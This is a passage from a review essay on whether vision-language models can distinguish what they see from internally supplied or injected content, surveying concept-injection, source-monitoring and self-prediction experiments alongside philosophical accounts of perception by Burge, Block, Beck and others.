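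The problem also arises while people are looking at something. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain that the brain reuses its visual system for imagining, so activity in that system doesn't show whether the couch is really in the doorway or the person is only imagining it there. A separate copy of the system would prevent this confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything the original had learned about how objects look and move. To tell imagination from perception, the brain might rely on rich sensory detail, which imagination often lacks, or on signs of deliberate control, which perception often lacks. But imagined images can be detailed or come to mind unbidden, and people also control what they see by directing their attention, so neither sign is decisive.

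In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. Nobody noticed the pictures. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) ran a modern version online. Participants imagined a striped pattern while watching flickering noise, and a barely visible real pattern faded in only on the last trial, so that nobody would learn to expect it. When its stripes ran in the direction they were imagining, 41% judged that something real had appeared, compared with 25% when the stripes were perpendicular. In the first group, those who judged it real also rated their imagery as more vivid. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals add together, and that people call the total real if it is strong enough. People don't seem to notice when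 this misleads them. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, participants reported a stimulus more often while imagining it, and were no less confident in those reports.

A VLM faces a similar problem because visual evidence and general knowledge end up in the same vectors. The residual stream adds their contributions together, and the size of each can't be recovered from the total alone. If the image adds 3 to the score for "red" and the language prior adds 1, the total is 4, and it is also 4 if the image adds 1 and the prior adds 3. To report the source correctly, the model would have to keep a separate record of it or infer it from other signs, as people seem to do. A VLM does have the advantage that the image enters at known places in the sequence.

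### Keeping the image apart from the text

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models can keep an image apart from the text beside it. They gave 11 open models photographs paired with captions that described something else, and asked either what was in the image or what was in the caption. They put the image first in half the tests and the caption first in the other half (except for one model with a fixed order), so that a model couldn't succeed by relying on order. If T answers describe the input the question asked about and N describe the other one, the model's selectivity is

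(T − N) / (T + N).

A model that always uses the right input scores 1, one with no preference scores 0, and one that always uses the wrong input scores −1. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models did much worse, and the older InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0.

The better models could be using either of two clues to tell the image from the caption. The first is the markers, which are the special tokens that developers put around the image and the word "Caption" that the prompt puts before the caption. The second is the difference between the visual and word vectors themselves, which a linear probe could separate perfectly before the language model's first layer had processed them. To find out which clue mattered, Hua and colleagues removed the markers from the prompts of three of the best models, or swapped them so that the caption's label came before the image.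 If the models relied only on the markers, swapping them would have made the models answer from the wrong input. Instead, selectivity fell but stayed well above zero.

Without the right markers, nearly all the harm was to questions about the caption. The models still described the image when asked about it, but their selectivity for the caption fell to about zero. A caption is text among other text, and its vectors don't identify it as a caption. The wording of the question mattered for the same reason. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed a marker when the question called the caption "the text", but relied heavily on one when the question called it "the document".

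The markers also affect the tokens that follow them. Hua and colleagues ran the models with the markers in place, saved the vectors of the image and the caption, and put these vectors into a run without markers. In two of the three models, selectivity for captions rose from about zero to about 0.6, so those vectors contained information about which input they belonged to. They also trained vectors to make a model answer from the wrong input. Adding these to the markers in the early or middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B lowered its selectivity almost to −1.

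So good open models register which input a piece of content came from, and they use that information. But these questions name a source and ask for its content, whereas a model that says "I see a dog" already has the content and has to identify its source. The experiments also don't cover content that the model supplied itself, because both pieces of content were in the input.

### Injecting a concept

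To test whether a model can recognise content that it didn't get from its input, a researcher has to know what that content is. Asking the model to imagine a dog doesn't work, because the model can then report "dog" from the prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's internal state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average state for other words, and added the difference to the model's state during an unrelated exchange. In that exchange, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

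These tests used Anthropic's Claude models with text only. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected concepts over the words of a sentence. The models could, at above-chance rates, both name the injected concept when asked what word they were thinking of and copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. In those cases, the models were not simply treating the injected concept as part of the text.

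Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, extended the method to six open VLMs. For each of 150 concepts, such as a dog or a lighthouse, they took the state at the last token of "Tell me about" followed by the word, subtracted the average over 50 unrelated words, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction v̂, they changed the model's state h at a chosen layer to

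h + α‖h‖v̂,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original state. They added it only where the model begins its answer and at every token it then writes, so the concept was never in the image or the question.

The model first received a plain grey image and had to fill in three fields: one word for the main object in the image (SEEN), yes or no (INJECTED), and one word for the injected thought (THOUGHT). The researchers explained in the prompt that an injected thought is separate from the image. A response counted as correct only if the model answered "yes" and named the injected concept under THOUGHT but not under SEEN. A program counted a word as naming the concept if its meaning was closer to that concept than to any of the other 149, so a random guess would match 0.7% of the time. The researchers used 50 concepts to choose the layer and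 strength for each model and kept the other 100 for a separate test.

### What the six models reported

Gemma-3-27B did best with the injection at layer 37 of 62 and α = 0.2. It reported an injection in 44.7% of trials and met all three conditions in 34.7%. On the 100 concepts not used to choose the settings, it met them in 33.0%. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. It never reported an injection when given random directions of the same relative strength. Injected concepts also never led it to answer "yes" to any of 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

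An injected "dog" might make the model more likely to write "dog" anywhere. To check this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt mentioned injected thoughts. Under a looser rule that also accepts associations, such as "loyalty" for "dog", the rates were 15.3% and 34.7%. The strict comparison is probably more trustworthy because it excludes such associations. But the result depends on the choice of control prompt, and one that asked for "a concept" or "an object" without mentioning injection might have brought out more of the injected words.

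The other five models showed no comparable ability:

| Model | Reports an injection: concept | Reports an injection: random direction | Names the concept as a thought | Names it as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
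| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | did not follow the format |

Both naming columns require the exact word. Qwen3-VL-8B reported injections more often than Gemma but could rarely name them, so noticing something unusual is a separate ability from identifying it. Four of the six models are smaller than Gemma-3-27B, and a fifth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. None of the six is a leading model of late 2026, and in Lindsey's tests the most capable models did best.

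Gemma's ability nearly disappeared when the image showed an object. Replacing the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object reduced the share of correct trials at layer 37 from 34.7% to 2.7%, although Gemma still usually named the visible object. With real photographs and a smaller set of concepts, the share fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. There was no such drop for injections four layers earlier, but Gemma got only about 8% of those right even with the grey image.

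To find where in the model the interference arises, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the vectors of the object's picture with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, Gemma was right about as often as with the grey image throughout. When it began at layer 25 or later, Gemma was right at most 2.7% of the time and reported the injected concept as the visible object in 69% to 77% of trials. A possible explanation is that by layer 25 the text positions already encoded that the picture showed an object, and the injection then supplied the object's name. The researchers say their results are consistent with this, but they didn't measure it directly.

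Small changes to the prompt had similarly large effects. The share of correct trials fell to 10.0% when the prompt lacked the sentence separating thoughts from the image, and to zero when it asked for INJECTED before SEEN. With a paraphrase of the whole prompt, Gemma instead gave false alarms, reporting an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects when nobody had injected anything. These "thoughts" were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. Gemma's low false-alarm rate of three in 972 trials therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the model.

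In at least one case, a model held the information but didn't report it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a direction at layer 45 that separated states leading to "yes" under INJECTED from those leading to "no". When they added this direction with the prompt that asked for INJECTED first, the share of correct trials rose from zero to 38.7%. A general push towards "yes" contains no information about which of 75 test concepts was injected, so the model must already have held that information. With the standard prompt, however, adding the direction produced false alarms in 83% of trials without an injection.

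### When an injected concept comes out as something seen

With the grey image, Gemma never named the injected concept under SEEN at α = 0.1, but it did in 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. This resembles Dijkstra and Fleming's finding that people take a signal for something real if it is strong enough.

But a simpler process could produce the same pattern. SEEN is the first field the model fills in, and a strong push towards "dog" may put the word into the first blank where an object's name fits, without the model judging where the dog came from. The separating sentence reduces such answers from 65% to about 23%, so the model's reading of the task matters, but this is weak evidence that it compares possible sources before answering.

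Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts into the visual tokens. Directions derived from words had no meaningful effect there, so they built directions from pictures. When they added these at layer 21 while Gemma viewed a grey image, Gemma named the concept as visible in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. Injections inside the vision encoder worked in up to 43% of trials, and Gemma never reported them as injected thoughts. But when they added random directions to the visual tokens, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma can therefore respond to a disturbance in the visual tokens, although it reports an injected coherent object as part of the picture.

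This last result isn't clearly a failure of reality monitoring. If someone altered the signals in a person's optic nerve to match those from a pizza, the person would say "I see a pizza", and we wouldn't blame their introspection. Similarly, the content reached Gemma's later layers through the visual tokens. A mistake about source is easier to establish when the content enters where the model writes its answer, because then no visual token carries it.

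The same injections affected ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while injecting an object that the photograph's labels didn't list. When they added the object's visual direction to the visual tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned it. When they added the word-based direction to the answer positions, 5% mentioned it with α = 0.2 and 42% with α = 0.4. Without an injection, or with a random direction, no caption mentioned the object. The injections had little effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about the object. The share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect.

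The captions show that content from inside the model can enter a description as though it came from the photograph, but not how often this happens without intervention. A language prior that favours a dining table in a kitchen could act much like a weak injection. To test this, researchers would have to find such a state in ordinary runs and see whether removing it also removed the false table from the description.

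### What introspection would require

If "I see" reports something about the model's own processing, it is an introspective claim. Lindsey sets four conditions for such a claim. The description of the internal state must be accurate. It must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This causal influence must be internal to the model and not pass through words the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, before or while it reports it.

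The last condition excludes answers that are accurate and depend on the model's internal state but don't involve the model recognising anything about itself. For example, a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and the next word is "love". Lindsey's prompt therefore asks whether the model detects an injected thought, since a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

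Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even this conclusion goes too far. One of their conditions for introspection is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on something in the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input's initial word vectors did at least as well as the models. So the models may have been classifying the text without using any privileged access.

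Their other condition, which they call second-order computation, is close to Lindsey's fourth. It requires a state that represents something about another of the model's states. Accurate reports can't establish that a model has such a state. Suppose an injection makes a vector unusually long, and a simple rule produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds some length. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing anything as an injection.

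Concept injection provides privileged access, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two text models that had seemed to detect injections, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. Gemma-3-27B largely passed the original test but failed the one with three answers.

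The same model, Gemma, did best in the tests with images. General sensitivity to anything unusual can't fully explain those results, because Gemma named the concept and didn't react to random directions added at the answer positions. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the text pushes the model towards a concept. Given how Gemma did in the test with three answers, it might well have named that concept correctly but mistaken it for an injected thought.

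### Applying the conditions to "I see"

A model's statement "I see a red light" is accurate only if the light is red and the model got the colour from the photograph.

A researcher could test whether the report depends on the source by keeping the content the same and changing only where it comes from. She could show the model the photograph in colour or in black and white, each with or without a caption stating that the light is red. The lamp's position in this photograph doesn't reveal its colour. The model should answer "the caption says it's red" when only the caption gives the colour, and "I see that it's red" when only the photograph does. A model that answers "I see" in both cases is using the words as a customary way to begin a description. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran this test.

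Privileged access is harder to show for seeing than for injected thoughts. Anyone who looks at a clear photograph of a red light can predict that a good model will say it sees one, so a correct report isn't evidence of privileged access. Images that models register differently make a better test. Suppose the light is so small that one model's visual tokens carry its colour and another's don't. If each model said "I can't make out the colour" only when a probe found no colour in its own states, and its statements predicted its own states better than they predicted the other model's, the statements would depend on more than the photograph.

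An experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggests that Gemma judges whether it intended an answer mainly by comparing the answer with the picture again. They showed it a picture, wrote its answer for it, and asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted the right object in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated word in 99%. When they injected the unrelated word beforehand, Gemma accepted it in at most 1.3% of trials, whereas Lindsey had found that a similar injection made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to accept a word it hadn't chosen. So if a user asks "Did you really see that?", a model may usefully recheck the picture without reporting how it produced its first answer.

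Second-order representation is the most demanding condition and the least important for someone who relies on the answers. A radiologist needs "I see a fracture" to depend on the scan and to change when the finding came from the patient's notes. A fairly simple mechanism could do that without representing the model's own states as such. However, a mechanism that produced "I see" whenever visual tokens were present would not be enough, because they are also present in the photograph of Rex. (Whether a model needs such self-representation to be conscious of what it sees is a separate question.)

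### Whether models know what they are bad at seeing

A model that can't report the source of a particular answer might still correctly predict that it will often misread small print. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this in 27 open models and 6 commercial ones. For each kind of visual task, such as counting or reading text, they gave the model a definition and two examples and asked how many of 100 new questions it would get right. They compared these predictions with the model's accuracy on 11 kinds of task.

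Of the 26 open models that followed the answer format, 23 were overconfident. On average, the 26 predicted 84% accuracy and achieved 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy by 18 and 12 percentage points, respectively. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly (86%, against an actual 87%), but it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding details in high-resolution images, where it achieved 94%.

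A model that knows its weaknesses has to predict lower scores on the tasks it is worse at. Kim and Moon tested this on pairs of tasks, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap. The open models scored 52%, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 42% when asked directly which of two tasks they would do better on. Ranking the tasks by the other open models' average accuracy scored 94%, because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them.

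A model could therefore predict its results well by knowing only what is hard for VLMs in general. To isolate knowledge of the model itself, let a_k be its accuracy on task k, p_k its prediction and m_k the other models' average accuracy. Kim and Moon fitted one straight line that predicts a_k from m_k and another that predicts p_k from m_k. What the lines leave over is

e_k = a_k − (b₀ + b₁m_k)  and  f_k = p_k − (c₀ + c₁m_k).

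If e_k is negative, the model does worse at task k than the other models' results would suggest. If f_k is also negative, the model predicted a lower score than general difficulty would explain. The correlation between e and f across the tasks measures how well the model predicts its own particular strengths and weaknesses, and it is zero for a model whose predictions reflect only what is hard for all models. The average for the open models was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so they may have lacked this ability.

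The models were also poor at predicting how image quality would affect them. Every open model underestimated how much crowded pictures would lower its counting accuracy, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Most overestimated the drop from blur.

Kim and Moon trained three open models to predict their own accuracy, and the models learned how accurate they were overall but not which tasks they were weak on. On kinds of task left out of the training, their average predictions came within about 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. But they correctly chose the easier of two new tasks only 48% to 68% of the time, and training on another model's results worked about as well as training on their own.

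Models' confidence in their answers was a better guide to their particular strengths and weaknesses than their predictions were. Kim and Moon gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. These averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.34. This is still weak, accounting for only about 7% of the variation. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was 0.46 with five questions of each kind and 0.78 with all the questions, compared with −0.03 for its stated predictions.

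Kim and Moon conclude that the models have information about their own weaknesses that they can't yet express in their answers. When they asked the open models right after an answer how likely it was to be correct, the correlation was only 0.13. But a low probability for one answer doesn't amount to knowledge of a weakness. Showing that a model is bad at reading charts takes an average over several questions, which the researchers calculated, not the model. A developer deciding which visual tasks to keep from an open model would still learn more from other models' results on those tasks than from asking the model.

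## Whether the models' visual states are perceptual states

People who build vision-language models (VLMs) use "perception" loosely. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey, defines it as a model's ability to extract the relevant visual information from an image, encode it in a meaningful form and match it with the text. A VLM that calls a lamp red because the lamp is red perceives the lamp in this sense. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025), which adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument to images, grants that accurate models have "mechanical perception" and denies only that this guarantees understanding.

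Philosophers usually require more for perception than a reliable response to a stimulus. A camera's light meter responds reliably to the brightness of a street, but few people would say that it perceives the street. Philosophers disagree about what the meter lacks. They also developed their criteria for people and other animals, so applying them to a VLM takes some extrapolation.

The answer also depends on which part of the VLM we apply them to. The candidates are the encoder's states, which depend only on the image; the visual tokens as the language model revises them from layer to layer; and the report. The report is the least natural candidate, because we take a person's statement "The light is red" to express what they saw rather than to be the seeing itself.

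### Sensory registration and perception

In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) distinguishes perception from what he calls sensory registration. A feature of the environment causes a registrational state, which has the function of correlating with that feature, but nothing in the state's nature makes it accurate or inaccurate. When a cloud passes over, cells in the eye respond less because less light reaches them, and this response is neither accurate nor inaccurate. But if someone sees a white wall as having turned grey, that perception is inaccurate because the wall is still white.

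Burge's sensory registration is narrower than the sense in which a VLM's states register information. Burge requires a state to have the function of correlating with what it registers, whereas researchers can recover information from a vector that has no function. The encoder's states correlate with features of the image, but whether training gives them the function of doing so depends on which theory of function is right. If training does give them that function, they meet Burge's requirements for sensory registration.

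For Burge, a perceptual state must have accuracy conditions, which are the ways the world would have to be for the state to be accurate. A model's report has them, because "The light is red" is false if the light is green. That doesn't make the report a perception, since a sentence in a weather forecast has accuracy conditions too. We therefore need to know whether any earlier state in the model has accuracy conditions of its own.

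Burge holds that perceptual states come with constancies, which are capacities to represent the same object or attribute even when the stimulation varies widely. He also thinks perception always comes with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation, and that these help guide action, even in very simple animals. The usual encoder retains nothing from one picture to the next, so it has no perceptual memory of its own. The visual tokens come closer to meeting these conditions, because they remain available while the model writes its answer, and a model that operates a computer relies on them to decide where to click. It is unclear whether they support any anticipation of how a scene will look next.

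### Testing for constancies

A white car under an orange street lamp can produce the same pixels as an orange car in daylight, but we usually still see the white car as white. This is colour constancy. Size constancy does the same for distance. An object's width in a photograph is roughly

w = f × S / d,

where S is its real width, d is its distance from the camera and f is a constant of the camera. A car 40 metres away is a quarter as wide in the picture as the same car at 10 metres, but people see two cars of about the same size.

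To show that a VLM has size constancy, a researcher would need to find an internal state that stays the same when an object's size (S) is fixed and its width in the image (w) changes. The state must also change when S changes and w doesn't, because otherwise a state that never changed would pass. The test should use objects whose usual size the model can't know, and cameras that the researcher didn't use to find the state. Changing the state should also change the model's answers.

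Most of the evidence so far comes only from the models' answers. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 236 experiments on 155 VLMs. The models averaged 72% on shape constancy, 59% on colour and 58% on size, and overall accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher with a tenfold increase in parameters. Leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored above 90%. But most of the test material was ordinary photographs and videos, so a model could use information about how big cars usually are to answer that a distant car is as big as a near one, even if no visual state corrects for distance. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models have "functional" constancy or only a "correlational" kind that comes from training on many similar examples.

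In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) removed that shortcut by generating scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones whose sizes were unrelated to their shapes. In one scene, a cube 1.12 units wide stands near the camera and spans 132 pixels. Farther away, a gap of 1.85 units between two other objects spans only 60 pixels. The cube would fit through the gap, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't. When Dan gave them an overhead map of the scene, all three answered that it would.

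Dan chose the statements so that just comparing things in the picture would give the right answer exactly half the time. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when this shortcut worked and 61% of the time when it didn't. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, the three models were right at least 99% of the time. So they could reason about a layout when given it, but often failed to work it out from the picture.

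The models also drew each scene from above. Dan scored how far the drawings corrected for the way a picture shortens depth, from 0 for a layout copied straight from the picture to 1 for the true layout. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 on the medium scenes and 0.12 on the hard ones. Opus 5.5 scored 0.60 and 0.63, which is close to what other experiments have found for people looking at real scenes. People also correct only partially, so a score below 1 doesn't count against a model.

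If drawings count as reports, Opus 5.5's reports pass a test of constancy by this measure about as well as people do, and GPT-5.5's fail it. But Opus 5.5 may have registered only where things were in the picture and then worked out the scene's layout from that, as a draughtsman could with a ruler. Burge would count that as thinking about the scene rather than perceiving it. Dan ran the models at a low reasoning setting, which makes explicit calculation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

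Dan used a linear probe on two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and recovered each object's true position on the ground from the language model's internal states. This may not show constancy, because exact pixel measurements alone predicted the positions about as well. The states may have carried only facts about the picture, which the probe learned to convert into positions on the ground. The models' own drawings kept only 25% and 31% of the true ratio of depth to width.

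The slant experiment in *Anchored, Not Graded* comes closer to showing a constancy in an encoder, because the encoder, rather than the probe, did most of the processing needed to recover the slant. The encoder would have a constancy only if the slant reading also stayed the same when texture, lighting and viewpoint changed. No experiment described so far shows size or colour constancy in the encoder's states or in the visual tokens.

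### Block's markers of perception

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, the philosopher Ned Block (2023) argues that perception differs from thought in the form of its representations, which are by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Like a map, an iconic representation varies by degrees as the scene does, and relations among its parts mirror relations in the scene. A nonconceptual representation doesn't use the concepts we reason with. A nonpropositional one lacks the structure of a sentence and has no equivalent of words such as "not" and "or". On Block's view, you can't see a light as red-or-green, though you can think that it is red or green.

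Block also uses several effects as markers of perception. One is adaptation, in which vertical lines look tilted to the right after someone stares at lines tilted to the left. Another is binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees one and then the other. Block's evidence comes almost entirely from vision in actual creatures, and he is less certain about what follows for robots.

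| Criterion | Encoder's states | Visual tokens in the language model | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iconic | Mostly passes | Partly passes | Fails |
| Nonconceptual | Probably passes | Doubtful after the early layers | Fails |
| Nonpropositional | Untested | Untested | Fails |
| Adaptation | Can't carry over between separate images | Untested | Untested |
| Rivalry | Can't alternate | Can't alternate | Untested |

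The case for iconic format is that each vector stands for a place in the picture, much as a point on a map stands for a place. Matching tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the information about a place stays with its token through nearly all the language model's layers. The resemblance to a map is imperfect, because each vector also contains information from other parts of the picture.

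Block cites infants as evidence for nonconceptual perception, because they can tell colours apart but can't yet use colour concepts, for example to keep track of an object while it is out of sight. The model that Gideoni and colleagues trained without captioned pizzas is a rough parallel, since its encoder could distinguish pizzas but the model seldom named them. Visual tokens are harder to classify as nonconceptual. By the middle layers of LLaVA-1.6, projecting a plate's tokens onto the vocabulary already yields the word "plate", which suggests that the tokens contain something like a concept.

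A fixed encoder that processes each image separately can't adapt as human vision does. The language model could, because its processing of later images in a conversation can draw on earlier ones. To test this, researchers could show a model twenty pictures of stripes tilted to the left, followed by one of vertical stripes, and use a probe to see whether the last picture's tokens indicate a tilt to the right. A shift only in the model's answer would be weaker evidence, since the model might just be describing the last picture in contrast to the others.

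Even a positive result would leave some doubt. Burge points out that adaptation to simple features carries over to any judgement based on them. If adapting to one set of shapes changes which facial expression someone reports, adaptation to the shapes may explain the whole change, and the representation of the expression may have formed after perception. In experiments Burge discusses, 55% of the aftereffect of viewing upright faces was specific to faces. Burge replies that this part could come from adaptation to shapes more typical of faces than the T-shapes used for comparison.

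Binocular rivalry hardly applies to a VLM. The usual design has no equivalent of a second eye, and the model computes the visual tokens for a picture once and reuses them, so they can't alternate while it answers. If a model shown a blend of a house and a face answered "house" on some runs and "face" on others, the difference might come only from random word sampling. The absence of rivalry is therefore weak evidence about whether a VLM perceives.

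### Whether format marks the border

Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, objects that iconic representations also occur outside perception. Long-tailed hummingbirds often fly more than half a kilometre for nectar. To time their visits well, they must combine the rate at which a flower refills with the time since they last emptied it. Beck argues that they can do this with map-like or scale-like quantities and no sentence-like thoughts, even though the flowers are too far away to perceive. Mental images raise the same difficulty. So being iconic would not be enough to make the states of a VLM's encoder perceptual.

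Beck proposes that perception needs current stimulation to continue. If you look at Times Square and then close your eyes, you can still judge that it was crowded, but you no longer see it. Beck now allows that the same capacity can work perceptually when a stimulus sustains it and cognitively when it runs without one.

A model that describes an X-ray nobody supplied isn't perceiving, but the same model may depend on the picture when it has one. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning, but 6.6% when the pictures and other media were removed. It passed only four tasks on all three attempts without them. Models depend much less on the images in some other benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks, many of the models' answers never changed and still earned credit.

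Beck's distinction between starting and sustaining a state suggests a further test. Researchers could let a model write "The light is red", delete the visual tokens, and ask about the light again. The model could still repeat its answer from the text, as a person can with their eyes closed. If it could no longer say where the lamp was or how bright it looked, those answers must depend on the visual tokens. The encoder's states depend on the image by design, but the light meter's states also depend on its stimulus, so stimulus-dependence helps to separate perception from thought but not from mere sensory registration.

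### Perception with concepts

Other philosophers deny that perception is free of concepts. Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, argue that we see simple properties such as colour and shape through mental qualities alone, but that seeing a dog as a dog also involves the concept of a dog. They identify mental qualities by their role in discrimination. The mental quality of a particular red is the property of a mental state that enables someone to tell that red from other colours.

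Berger and Rosenthal, unlike Burge, hold that even these simple states can be accurate or inaccurate. On their view, a mental quality of red is accurate if and only if a corresponding instance of visible red caused it. They also doubt that constancies require a special kind of perceptual content. When we look at a square from an angle, they say, we have a trapezoidal mental quality and conceptualise the object as square. They cite an experiment in which people judged colour constancy faster and more accurately when asked about the colour of a piece of paper than when asked about the colour by itself. On this view, a VLM with no constancies in its encoder could still perceive if it had mental qualities.

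The encoder's states play a role in discrimination. If a model answers "red" to red lamps and "green" to green ones because of the picture, some difference in those states must explain the difference in its answers. Researchers could also ask a model which of two shades is closer to a third, repeat this for many shades, and compare the resulting "quality space" with the arrangement of the encoder's vectors. But the definition specifies only which mental quality a state has if the state is mental, so a good match couldn't show that a VLM has mental states.

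On this view, the visual tokens are the model's best candidates for states of seeing a dog as a dog. Berger and Rosenthal require the concept to come directly from the mental qualities and to be more closely integrated with them than a later belief would be. When the image comes before the question, the word "plate" in the visual tokens for a plate must come from the picture and the model's general knowledge, not from the question. The model's report looks more like a later belief.

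Finding the word "dog" isn't enough to show that the concept is present, however. Berger and Rosenthal point out that seeing a dog supports the thought that there is a mammal, while seeing the doglike qualities of a mannequin does not. A researcher could copy the visual tokens from a photograph of a real dog into a run on a photograph of a dog mannequin and ask whether the picture shows a living mammal. If the answer changed to "yes", the tokens would at least have contributed to the right inference. That would be better evidence of a concept than the rank of a word, though the tokens might also have carried information about fur and other cues that distinguish a dog from a mannequin.

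### Recognising a bear but misjudging a line

Burge claims that a visual system can represent something as a body or a face only by attributing simpler properties to it, such as shape or motion. Vision tests by Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) seem to cast doubt on this, at least for VLMs. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests, 29 of them from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess vision. For comparison, they used published scores for healthy adults or collected new ones online.

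On average, the models slightly outperformed people on tests of high-level recognition, such as naming objects from outlines. They did much worse on tests of comparing line lengths or circle sizes, or separating overlapping shapes. Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant deficit. GPT-4o and Claude fell below that threshold on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini on 16.

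In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes and patterns. Such patients usually have trouble recognising objects too. Patients who can recognise everyday objects but struggle with geometric shapes or overlapping figures are extremely rare.

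If the models recognise a bear without representing its shape, then either Burge's claim doesn't hold for every visual system or the models aren't perceiving the bear. But the tests don't show that the models don't represent its shape. They could name bears from silhouettes, which leave out colour and texture, so they must have registered something about the outline. Burge's claim is also about attributing a shape to a thing while recognising it, which is a different task from comparing two shapes on request. Someone might represent the length of each of two lines but be poor at comparing them.

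The design of the tests adds to the doubt. Most of the naming tasks were high-level tests, so the kind of answer required may explain some of the difference. Some tests of intermediate vision had only five trials. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones vary widely on simple visual judgements. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes four commercial models asked which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97% right and Gemini 43%, although Gemini gave the same answers 96% of the time when retested.

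A defender can reply that the models register the simple properties and fail only in reporting them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Grid2Matrix*. They showed models a square grid of coloured cells and asked them to write it out as numbers, one for each colour. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97% of the 6-by-6 grids perfectly and none of the 9-by-9 ones. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 35% of the cells right in 12-by-12 grids, where guessing gives 33%. Yet a probe on Qwen's encoder recovered every cell in 32-by-32 grids.

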